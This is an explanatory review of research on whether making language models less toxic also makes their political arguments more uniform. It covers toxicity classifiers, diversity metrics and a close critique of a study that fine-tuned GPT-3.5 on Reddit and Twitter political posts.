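# Does making language models less toxic make their arguments more uniform?

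## Toxicity, incivility and variety in argument

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, a fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next. Developers train these models on huge collections of writing, much of it from the web, so the models can reproduce the insults, threats and slurs found there. Developers try to prevent this by filtering offensive text out of the training data, training the model further on civil examples, rewarding inoffensive answers, or instructing the model to be respectful. Detoxification is any method that lowers the toxicity of a model's output.

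Detoxifying a language model may also make its arguments more uniform. People who argue about politics concede points, mock, cite figures, tell stories about their own lives and appeal to fairness. A model that no longer produces slurs may also do these things less often. That would matter wherever people use models to draft political posts, assist online discussions or simulate public debate for research.

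### From base model to prompt

The first stage of training produces a base model, which learns only to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. The main phase of pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Two shorter phases followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and factual questions, the other towards long documents. Little in this training steers a model towards politeness. If the text so far is an angry thread about immigration, a likely continuation is another angry comment.

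Post-training covers everything after that. It usually starts with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For an assistant, these are requests paired with good answers, but a researcher can also fine-tune a model on posts from an internet forum so that it argues the way people argue there. Preference training comes next. In the standard method, described in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Olmo 3 learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Its developers then add a round of reinforcement learning, which reinforces behaviour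 that earns a reward, such as solving a mathematics problem correctly.

A prompt is the text given to a model when someone uses it, and it does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Zero-shot prompting only states the task, while few-shot prompting adds a few examples of the desired output. A safety prompt is a standing instruction to be respectful and avoid harmful content, which the operator of a service places before the user's request. Developers can address abuse during training or through prompts, and the effects may differ. Filtering pretraining data limits what the model learns from, whereas a safety prompt acts on a model that has already learned the abusive material and everything around it. Whoever controls the prompt can also remove the safety instruction.

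### Rude speech and intolerant speech

Toxicity is how likely readers are to take a text as rude, disrespectful or hateful. A classifier, a program trained on human judgements, usually estimates it as a score from 0 to 1. Incivility is language in a discussion that human readers label as abusive, insulting or threatening. Both terms cover rudeness and hostility to a group's rights, which are worth distinguishing in politics.

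The comment "This bill is garbage and the clowns who wrote it can't do arithmetic. It funds a ten-year road programme with a tax that expires after three" is rude, but it gives a reason that any reader can check. Another comment, "With the greatest respect to everyone here, people on welfare should not have the vote," uses no rude words while proposing to strip a whole class of citizens of a basic right. If it named a religious minority instead of people on welfare, it would be hateful but just as courteous.

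In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini defines incivility purely by tone, so deleting the vulgar word or the name-calling makes a comment civil without changing its substance. Intolerance is speech that threatens people, discriminates against them or would shut them out of public life. Rossini gives the exclusion of welfare claimants as an example. Violent threats therefore count as intolerance, though other researchers often class them as incivility. Incivility and intolerance can vary independently, and *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, an experiment in Brazil, Germany, the UK and the US, manipulates them separately.

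Rossini's coders labelled 12,330 Facebook and news-site comments on Brazilian political news stories from 2015. They marked 37.8% as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments were civil in tone. The odds that a comment gave reasons for its opinion were about 61% higher if it was uncivil, but lower if it was intolerant. *More Than Just Shouting?* (Rossini, 2021) also finds that much online vitriol targets politicians and comes with justified opinions, which fits the comment about the road bill.

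The Brazilian figures are correlations from one country, and the coders did not judge the quality of the reasons. Even so, a perfect rudeness filter would delete more than a third of the comments in Rossini's sample, probably including a disproportionate share of the reasoned ones. It would reduce the share of intolerant comments only from 7.8% to about 6%.

Civility still has benefits. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025, Science Advances) reports an experiment with 3,303 people in the US and the UK. Participants wrote their position on a political issue that mattered to them and gave their reasons. A language model then immediately wrote a counterargument to each position, which participants saw as a reply from another social media user. The researchers randomly varied whether this reply was respectful or sarcastic,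 whether it offered evidence or only emotion, whether it signalled openness to compromise, and whether it named a party. Participants answered it, and three human coders rated their answers. An answer counted as high-quality if it gave a clearly reasoned justification or showed willingness to compromise, and contained neither disrespect nor a partisan attack.

A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality answers by nine percentage points, evidence by six and openness to compromise by five. With every element at its favourable setting, the estimated share rose from 24% to 47%. Some of the nine-point gain follows from the definition, since a disrespectful answer cannot count as high-quality and people tend to reply in the tone they receive. But respect and evidence also made participants more open to other viewpoints on the issue. Evidence helped about as much in a sarcastic reply as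 in a respectful one. None of the treatments measurably changed anyone's position.

The experiment covered a single exchange and did not measure variety. Its most successful counterargument follows a fixed outline of respectful disagreement, then evidence, then an offer to keep talking. A single exchange cannot show whether that outline would work as well if every reply on a platform followed it.

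### What can vary in an argument

Rhetorical diversity is the range of argument moves, tones and styles across a set of texts. Texts can differ in wording and style, such as vocabulary, sentence length, dialect or sarcasm. They can also differ in argument moves, the recognisable acts that make up an argument. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) look for moves such as agreeing or disagreeing with another view, citing a law or a study, invoking a forum's rules, and appealing to what most people believe. The positions people take can also vary, and *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) cites earlier research on how a limited range of perspectives online can increase polarization.

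Variety at one of these levels is weak evidence of variety at the others. Ten replies on rent control might differ in every sentence but all oppose it and cite an economist. Another ten might split evenly for and against it but all use the same three-paragraph format.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a framework for judging when varied output is desirable, distinguishes variety across a model's answers from the presence of several perspectives within one answer, and observes that current models favour the latter. A paragraph that sets out what supporters and opponents of rent control believe presents several perspectives, but a thousand near-copies of it on a forum add no new ones.

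Kirk and colleagues also distinguish variety among the answers to one prompt from variety across prompts. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the 16 differed from one another. Then they took one output per input and measured how much those 500 differed. When variety within a prompt is low, someone who asks repeatedly for an argument against a carbon tax keeps getting the same one. Low variety across prompts means that arguments about carbon taxes and about abortion share a tone and structure, which is closer to what people mean when they call a model's writing formulaic. When models summarised Reddit posts, preference training reduced variety within a prompt sharply and variety across prompts slightly, compared with fine-tuning on examples alone. These drops appeared in both wording and meaning, but a test of how often outputs contradicted each other showed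 no meaningful difference.

Low variety is easy to overstate, because answers to the same prompt always resemble each other to some degree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers to each open-ended question from each of 25 models. They found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came, on average, from about eight different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that two answers to the same question share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the similarity threshold that Jiang's team used as a sign of convergence. The objection does not refute the finding, because the original same-prompt pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often.

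When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses used a river, but about three dozen rarer images also appeared. Detoxification could similarly make sarcasm or personal anecdote rare in political arguments, or it could remove them entirely. If a style is only rare, a better prompt may bring it back, but if it is gone, restoring it would require a change in training.

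### Why removing abuse might narrow the output

A filter meant to remove abuse may also delete text that only resembles it, such as angry or sarcastic writing. Coders in the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues counted sarcasm as disrespect, along with name-calling, so a filter trained on labels like theirs would learn to remove sarcasm. A filter may also remove text written in dialect. Dhingra cites 2025 work by Mire and colleagues which found that reward models penalise African American English. Those models score answers and do not select training data, so this is only an analogy, but a data filter with the same bias would leave a model with fewer examples of the way many people write.

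Replacing abusive text with civil text carries a different risk, because civil text often comes from a single source. Churina and Jaidka's low-incivility corpus comes from Change My View, a heavily moderated Reddit forum where users must argue their case and stay open to persuasion. Posts there averaged 600 words, against 117 for the replies to members of the US Congress that the researchers took from Twitter. A model fine-tuned on the forum learns its style along with its civility, so if the output is stiff, the cause may be the style rather than the civility.

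Preference training could narrow output even without a filter or a special corpus. Raters will disagree about whether a barbed joke improves an argument, but few will object to a mild sentence, so training towards their average choice should favour the least offensive phrasing. This explanation is plausible, but variety also fell in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, where the preferences concerned the quality of summaries. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also reports losses of variety alongside clear gains in quality, on tasks mostly unrelated to abuse. A polite assistant may therefore be monotonous because of preference training in general.

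At least part of the loss of variety must come from the way training pushes the model towards raters' preferences, not from the preferences themselves. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and kept whichever one the reward model scored highest. This selection used the same learned preferences as the training, yet variety across prompts, in wording and in meaning, stayed as high as before or rose.

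Cautious instructions might by themselves make arguments more uniform, most of all in counterspeech, meaning non-abusive replies that argue against hateful speech. Suppose a comment claims that immigrants pay no tax. A reply could cite tax receipts, ask for a source, or point out that the commenter's own grandparents were immigrants. A model under a strong instruction to avoid harm may instead write that the comment is hurtful and that everyone deserves respect. That reply would fit almost any hateful comment, so replies to different claims would start to look alike. Dhingra points out that consistent behaviour is a goal of safety work, which gives developers little reason to notice the similarity.

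All four mechanisms depend on abusive text containing variety worth keeping, and it may not. Suppose ten replies to a politician include four that say "hypocrite" in slightly different words and six that each make a separate point. Before filtering, 6 of the 45 pairs are near-duplicates. If a filter removes the four insults, none of the remaining 15 pairs are near-duplicates, so average variety rises and only the insult is lost. If each of the four rude replies had instead made its own objection, the same filter would have removed four of the ten arguments. Rossini found that uncivil comments often include reasons, which makes the second case harder to dismiss, although many other people may have already given the same reasons.

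## How toxicity and variety are measured

Researchers need separate scores for toxicity and variety to tell whether a filter removed only insults or also removed arguments. The toxicity score depends on the classifier and on how many outputs the researcher samples, while the variety score depends on how the researcher defines similarity between texts.

### Scoring toxicity

The standard tool for measuring toxicity has been Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened in 2017. It returns a toxicity score for any text a researcher sends. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and its definition includes unreasonable comments. Researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5.

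A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single score reveals little about the model. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and used the first halves as prompts. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt from each model. If $t_{mk}$ is the toxicity of continuation $k$ of prompt $m$, and there are $M$ prompts, then

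$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_{k}\, t_{mk}$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, the early OpenAI model GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

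Both measures describe the worst case, so they rise with the number of samples. If 2% of a model's outputs are toxic and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 is $1 - 0.98^{25}$, or about 40%. Some researchers instead report the toxic fraction, the share of all outputs above the threshold, so the same model could appear as 40% toxic in one study and 2% toxic in another.

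Unlike the toxic fraction, the worst-case measures also depend on variety. Suppose two models each produce toxic text 4% of the time. The first gives every prompt 24 harmless continuations and one toxic one, so its toxicity probability is 100%. The second gives each prompt 25 near-copies of one continuation, which is toxic for 4% of prompts, so its toxicity probability is 4%. Training that only made a model repeat itself could therefore lower its toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity without making its average output less toxic.

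These figures can be no more accurate than the classifier that produces them. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but only 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2. Political text is harder to classify. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Gervais and colleagues between Perspective scores and human labels of incivility in congressional tweets. The F1 score was 0.33 even at the most favourable threshold. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged, and a perfect tool would score 1.

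Perspective also tends to miss hate that a reader has to infer, so a courteous proposal to take the vote away from welfare claimants would probably score low. It often wrongly flags counterspeech and African American English as toxic. It processes only the first 501 characters of a text (fewer than a hundred words), a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. Posts in Churina and Jaidka's Change My View corpus averaged 600 words, so a Perspective score for one would cover little more than its opening.

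Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues object that half of the comments Jigsaw used for calibration were toxic, which is far from the proportion in any real discussion. If 5% of the comments on a forum are toxic, and they resemble the toxic comments in Jigsaw's set, a comment that scores 0.9 has only about a one in three chance of being toxic. At a score of 0.5, the chance is one in twenty. Scores can still rank texts or models, but the share of texts that score above 0.5 is not an estimate of how much abuse a forum contains.

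### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues responded to the closure by reviewing 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques, 83 compared Perspective with other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

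Because of this reliance, results from different dates did not match. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions or announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored Gehman's prompts with Perspective in February 2023, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored stored outputs from the 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd.

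This problem especially affects detoxification research. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of a method that had appeared only months earlier and found that its expected maximum toxicity had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method that spring and copied a rival's figures from an older paper could have reported a nearly ten-point improvement that came entirely from changes in the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues advise rescoring every text in a comparison and giving the date. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible once the service closes, but Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed record.

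Hartmann and colleagues also found that Perspective was used circularly. It supplied labels for training other toxicity classifiers, filtered the text used to train language models, and then scored the resulting systems. If Perspective wrongly filters out African American English and then scores a model trained on the remaining text, the toxicity score is low and the original mistake counts as a success. A separate measure of variety is necessary because a low score cannot distinguish a model that no longer produces slurs from one that no longer produces a dialect. Hartmann and colleagues inferred this loop from how the papers used the tool and did not measure how much error it adds to any particular model.

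The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change without changing its name, much as Perspective did. Newer "guard" models, such as Llama Guard, take their definition of abuse from a prompt, so two researchers can use the same model and measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions.

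### Counting words

Lexical diversity is variety of words and word sequences. The usual measure, distinct-*n*, goes back to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, who wanted to improve chat models that gave safe replies such as "I don't know" to almost anything. An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* words. If a set of texts contains $T$ *n*-grams in total, of which $U$ are different, then

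$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{U}{T}$$

Take four replies to a proposal to lower the voting age to sixteen:

- "Sixteen-year-olds pay tax, so they should vote."
- "People taxed at sixteen deserve a ballot."
- "Few teenagers follow politics, so keep it at eighteen."
- "Leave the age alone; most adolescents ignore public affairs."

The replies contain 32 words, counting "sixteen-year-olds" as one, and only "so" and "at" occur twice. Distinct-1 is therefore 30/32, or 0.94, and distinct-2 is 1 because no two-word sequence repeats. Both scores are at or near the maximum of 1, even though the replies make only two arguments.

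Distinct-*n* also falls as texts get longer, because any writer soon has to reuse words like "the" and "of". *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes a correction, expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD:

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size, and the denominator is the average number of different items in $T$ random draws from $V$ equally likely ones. Across several dialogue datasets, the plain score fell steadily with length, while the corrected score stayed level.

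However, the correction has little effect on small samples. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and sixteen replies of a hundred words each, $T$ is about 1,600 and the denominator is about 1,587, so the score changes by less than 1%. Some words are also much more common than others, and their repetition will still lower the score of the longer text. Researchers therefore need texts of similar length to compare short political replies fairly, whichever version of the score they use.

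### Comparing meanings

Semantic diversity is variety of meaning. To estimate it, researchers usually convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For $K$ outputs with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the mean pairwise distance is

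$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

An ideal embedding model would give a similarity of 1 to the two tax replies and to the two replies about teenagers' lack of interest, and 0 to every other pair. Four of the six pairs would then differ completely, so $D$ would be 4/6, or 0.67.

Another approach, from *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022), asks whether the outputs contradict one another. A classifier estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the version that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses, $s_{ij}$ is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions, and

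$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

The result is 0 if all the outputs entail each other, 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh entailments. The voting-age replies score 1.33 if those within each pair entail each other perfectly and those in different pairs contradict each other perfectly. This is the only one of these measures that responds directly to texts taking opposite sides. But the classifier learned from single sentences, so the program compares replies sentence by sentence, first with first and second with second. Two replies that make the same points in opposite order may therefore look less alike than they are.

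Neither distance gives a number of arguments. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, does. It starts from a table $S$ of the similarities between every pair of outputs. For the voting-age replies the table is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The next step is to divide the table by the number of outputs and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These add up to 1, and when the outputs fall into cleanly separate groups, each non-zero eigenvalue is one group's share of the total. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

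$$\text{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

In the example the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is log 2, and its exponential is 2, so the four replies are as varied as two completely different ones. Four identical replies would score 1, and four unrelated ones would score 4.

Because the Vendi score is a count, it doubles each time the number of groups doubles in a large, evenly split sample. As the sample goes from two groups to four to eight, mean pairwise distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, so losing half the arguments in an already varied sample would barely lower the mean distance.

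Now suppose a cautious model answers the voting-age proposal with these four replies:

- "Every voice in this debate deserves respect."
- "Let us listen courteously to one another."
- "All opinions merit a polite hearing."
- "We should treat each view with respect."

They amount to one platitude in four wordings. Only "respect" recurs among their 27 words, so they beat the real arguments on distinct-1. The measures of meaning put them at the bottom of the scale, again assuming an ideal embedding model and classifier:

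| Measure | Two arguments, each made twice | One platitude, made four times |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Distinct-2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.67 | 0 |
| Contradiction score | 1.33 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 1 |

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found the same divergence in real models, whose outputs sometimes became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning after post-training.

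Unlike the ideal embedding model, real ones also respond to the subject that the replies share. If an embedding model gave every opposing pair a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0, the eigenvalues would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the Vendi score would drop from 2 to 1.38. A score of 1.38 therefore need not mean that a language model has almost stopped presenting a second position. Vendi scores are comparable only if they come from the same embedding model and the same prompts.

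### Counting argument moves

Entropy can also summarise the moves in a set of arguments, without any embeddings. Ecologists use its exponential as an effective number of species: a forest with many species, nearly all of whose trees are oaks, counts as having little more than one. If $p_i$ is the share of all moves that belong to type $i$, the effective number of moves is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right)$$

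The effective number of move types equals a Vendi score in which two moves have similarity 1 if they are of the same type and 0 otherwise. If 40% of a model's moves before fine-tuning are disagreement, 30% citation of a source, 20% appeals to shared norms and 10% agreement, the effective number is 3.6. If agreement makes up 85% after fine-tuning and the other types 5% each, the effective number halves to 1.8, even though all four types still occur.

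Developers may care more about whether a move has disappeared than about whether it has become rare. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores with an adjustable setting called the order. Low orders give more weight to rare items, and the infinite order gives the most weight to duplicates. For the 85–5–5–5 split, order zero counts the moves that occur and gives 4, while the infinite order depends only on the most common move and gives 1.2. Detecting rare moves also requires large samples, because a move that a model makes in 1% of its texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100.

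The effective number of moves depends heavily on the list of moves coders use. If they split "citing a source" into citing a law, a study and a news report, the number may rise even though the text is the same. Two posts that cite different studies for different conclusions also count as making the same move. Counts of moves are closer to rhetorical diversity than embeddings are, but they leave out tone and position unless coders record them too.

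### What can distort a comparison

Length affects measures of meaning less predictably than measures of words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, answers averaged 137 words on a set of maths problems and 142 on a set of trick questions across 13 models. The mean embedding distances were 0.128 and 0.262, so length does not determine the score. Because the tasks differ, the comparison does not show whether lengthening the answers to a single question would change it.

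Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. For the Olmo 3 base model, lowering the temperature from the recommended 1.0 to 0.6 reduced EAD by 18%, mean embedding distance by 11% and the contradiction score by 3%. A second sampling setting changed at the same time, so temperature may not explain the full reductions. Anyone who compares a base model at its usual temperature with an assistant at a lower one could mistake part of the difference between them for an effect of training.

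Incoherence is harder to deal with because gibberish is extremely varied. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the Vendi score with a separate measure of quality. This is simple in mathematics. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* recalculates variety among correct answers only, which separates different solutions from different mistakes. Political arguments have no answer key, so a base model that wanders off the subject may look more varied than an assistant that stays on it, and a high contradiction score may reflect either several positions or confusion. Researchers can discard incoherent texts first, but a strict filter could also discard unusual arguments, which are part of the variety they are trying to measure.

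### Whether one number is enough

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with human judgement and with 24 other measures. Together, the 25 measures cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. The researchers took 90 pairs of model answers, each pair responding to the same question, and edited some of them to vary features such as headings and bullet points while keeping the content. Three people rated each pair from 1 to 5 for overall similarity, and a day later rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately.

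Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. Matching the answers sentence by sentence did better, at 0.606. This method finds each sentence's closest match in the other answer, then combines the average scores from both directions. BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, also did better than embedding similarity, at 0.538. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with the ratings of form (0.140), while checking whether both answers used lists had a correlation of 0.590.

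In one pair, two explanations of the same graph theory term had an embedding similarity of 0.852, even though their definitions were incompatible. Raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity in meaning and 1 for similarity in form. Ninety pairs are too few to settle which measure of meaning is best, and the questions were everyday chatbot requests, not political disputes. But in the ratings, form was associated with overall similarity even after the researchers controlled for meaning.

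Qiu and colleagues then compared answers from 18 models to 279 questions, with at least 30 usable answers per model to each question. They wanted to avoid the weak baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated ones. So they set the distance between models against the distance among one model's own answers to the same question:

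$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between answers from different models, $D_{\text{intra}}$ the average between answers from the same model, and $D_{\text{random}}$ the average between random pairs of answers from the whole collection. If $N$ is 1, answers from two models differ no more than two answers from the same model. $N$ was 0.905 when measured with embeddings, which makes the models look nearly interchangeable, but 0.341 with BLEU. It was only 0.115 for stock openings such as "That's a great question", because some models use them habitually and others hardly at all.

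The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Among fifteen open models released between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between different models' answers shrank by 10.0%, while the sentence-by-sentence distance grew by 9.6%. Answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, while answers from the same model grew closer together on 17 of 22. Someone who drafts every post with one assistant would therefore tend to get more repetitive text than before, but a forum whose members use different assistants might not become more uniform. The models' size and design also changed over those years, so the trend does not isolate the effect of any one training method.

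Post-training produced a similar split between the measures. The embedding distance between two families of models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training. By the end of post-training, however, the two families differed more in their use of headings and stock openings, which embeddings alone would not have shown.

No single measure can therefore capture variety, and even these 25 omit much of what matters in political argument. They include an emotion classifier and a check for stock openings, but none identifies which side a text takes, or whether it concedes a point, mocks an opponent or cites a source. Identifying these features requires human coders or a classifier built for the purpose.

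## GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on Reddit and Twitter politics

Churina and Jaidka's *Incivility and Rigidity*, which they presented at a language resources conference in May 2026, is one of the few direct tests of the question because it examines both abuse and argument moves in political text written by a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the original free version of ChatGPT, on political posts from Reddit and Twitter, then compared its arguments with those of the unmodified model and with posts by people. The abstract calls the Reddit-trained model's arguments "safer but rhetorically rigid". If that is right, civil training data can make political argument more uniform. But the published figures give little support to "safer" and almost none to "rigid".

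An early version of the paper, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance* (Churina and Jaidka, 2024), drew a different conclusion from much the same results. Its abstract reports that the Reddit-trained models scored highest on discussion quality and does not mention rigidity. The early version calls some outputs "robotic", but these came from GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, instructed to be polite. It describes the Reddit-trained model as sounding like a typical social media user.

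### The posts and their labels

The posts come from CLAPTON, the Corpus for the Linguistic Analysis of Political Talk Online. For the Twitter part, described in *Developing A Multilabel Corpus for the Quality Assessment of Online Political Talk*, Jaidka (2022) collected replies posted to 536 members of the US Congress between January 2017 and March 2018, and recruited 564 crowd workers in the United States to label a random sample. Four workers read each tweet. The final collection has 5,585 tweets.

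Three of the six labels are relevant here. A post has justification if it supports its point with facts, links, feelings or personal experience. It has reciprocity if it asks a genuine question. It is uncivil if it is abusive, racist, threatening or exaggerated, so an exaggerated post can count as uncivil even if it insults nobody.

The workers often disagreed, most of all on incivility, where any two gave the same answer only 58.5% of the time. Sarcasm and irony made all six labels harder to apply. One of the Reddit posts that Churina and Jaidka print as an example of incivility contains no insult; the commenter explains that an opinion reflects "my experience as a Black American". Another uses a vulgar phrase to say that Donald Trump does not need to be politically correct because he does not depend on other people's money. A filter based on these labels would delete personal testimony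 and a reasoned claim along with the abuse.

The corpus is also less varied than its size suggests. Jaidka tripled the Twitter data by machine, translating tweets into Spanish and back and replacing words with likely alternatives. Churina and Jaidka's Twitter set has 16,845 posts, almost exactly three times 5,585, so about two-thirds of them are probably machine-made paraphrases. The Reddit set may contain paraphrases too, since its size is also a multiple of three.

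### Training sets and prompts

Churina and Jaidka divided CLAPTON into four overlapping sets:

| Set | Posts |
|---|---|
| Reddit and Twitter together | 25,527 |
| Reddit only | 8,682 |
| Twitter only | 16,845 |
| Reddit and Twitter, uncivil posts removed | 23,970 |

They held back part of each set for testing and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the rest for four epochs (full passes through the training posts). If each tweet came with two paraphrases, the model saw some version of each training tweet about twelve times. That much repetition could encourage a model to copy stock phrases, whether or not the posts are rude.

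To generate an argument, the researchers used a program called KeyBERT to reduce a held-back post to its key phrases, so the model received the post's subject without its tone. They prompted the model to act as a social media user interested in politics, and gave it the key phrases, a platform to imitate and one of two styles. The justification style called for reporting or checking facts, looking for common ground and offering evidence. The reciprocity style called for asking questions that would draw out opinions or information.

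The researchers tested zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting and the fine-tuned models, each with and without a tone instruction. This instruction required comments to be respectful, free of swear words, positive and constructive.

Perspective then scored each text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for four desirable qualities: respect, compassion, curiosity and affinity. It also scored the original human posts in the same way, and these served as the baseline.

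The main results table does not distinguish outputs generated with the tone instruction from those generated without it. In Churina and Jaidka's printed examples, the zero-shot and few-shot outputs come from a politeness prompt, while the fine-tuned outputs come from a simple one. If the outputs behind the table's averages were produced the same way, any gap between prompting and fine-tuning is partly due to the politeness prompt.

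### Whether the Reddit-trained model is safer

The human Reddit posts used for fine-tuning had a mean toxicity of 0.180. The fine-tuned model's arguments averaged 0.210, while the unmodified model's averaged 0.064 when its prompt included a few Reddit examples.

The Reddit-trained model was also no less toxic than the other two models. Churina and Jaidka report a mean toxicity of 0.180 for the Twitter-trained model, and the early version gives 0.176 for a model trained on both platforms. The later abstract states that cross-platform training amplifies toxicity, but 0.176 is below both the Reddit-trained model's score and the 0.187 of the mixed human posts.

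Effect sizes help to show which of these gaps are large. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by their typical spread. If the means are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$, then for groups of equal size

$$d=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The means and standard deviations in the early version give these values for toxicity:

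| Comparison | Means | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-trained model vs human Reddit posts | 0.210 vs 0.180 | 0.20 |
| Reddit-trained model vs model trained on both | 0.210 vs 0.176 | 0.22 |
| Reddit-trained model vs few-shot prompting on Reddit | 0.210 vs 0.064 | 1.20 |
| Model trained on both vs human posts from both | 0.176 vs 0.187 | −0.07 |
| Model trained on both vs few-shot prompting on both | 0.176 vs 0.073 | 0.82 |

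The later version reports an effect of *d* = 0.8 without naming the comparison, so a reader could easily take it for the gap between the Reddit-trained and Twitter-trained models. The early version gives the same figure for the Reddit-trained model compared with few-shot prompting, with the fine-tuned model being more toxic. That attribution looks wrong, because the gap between those two comes to 1.2, and no choice of group sizes would bring it below 0.9. A value of 0.8 fits the comparison between the model trained on both platforms and few-shot prompting. Under either attribution, the figure shows that fine-tuned models were more toxic than prompted ones and is not evidence in favour of Reddit as training data.

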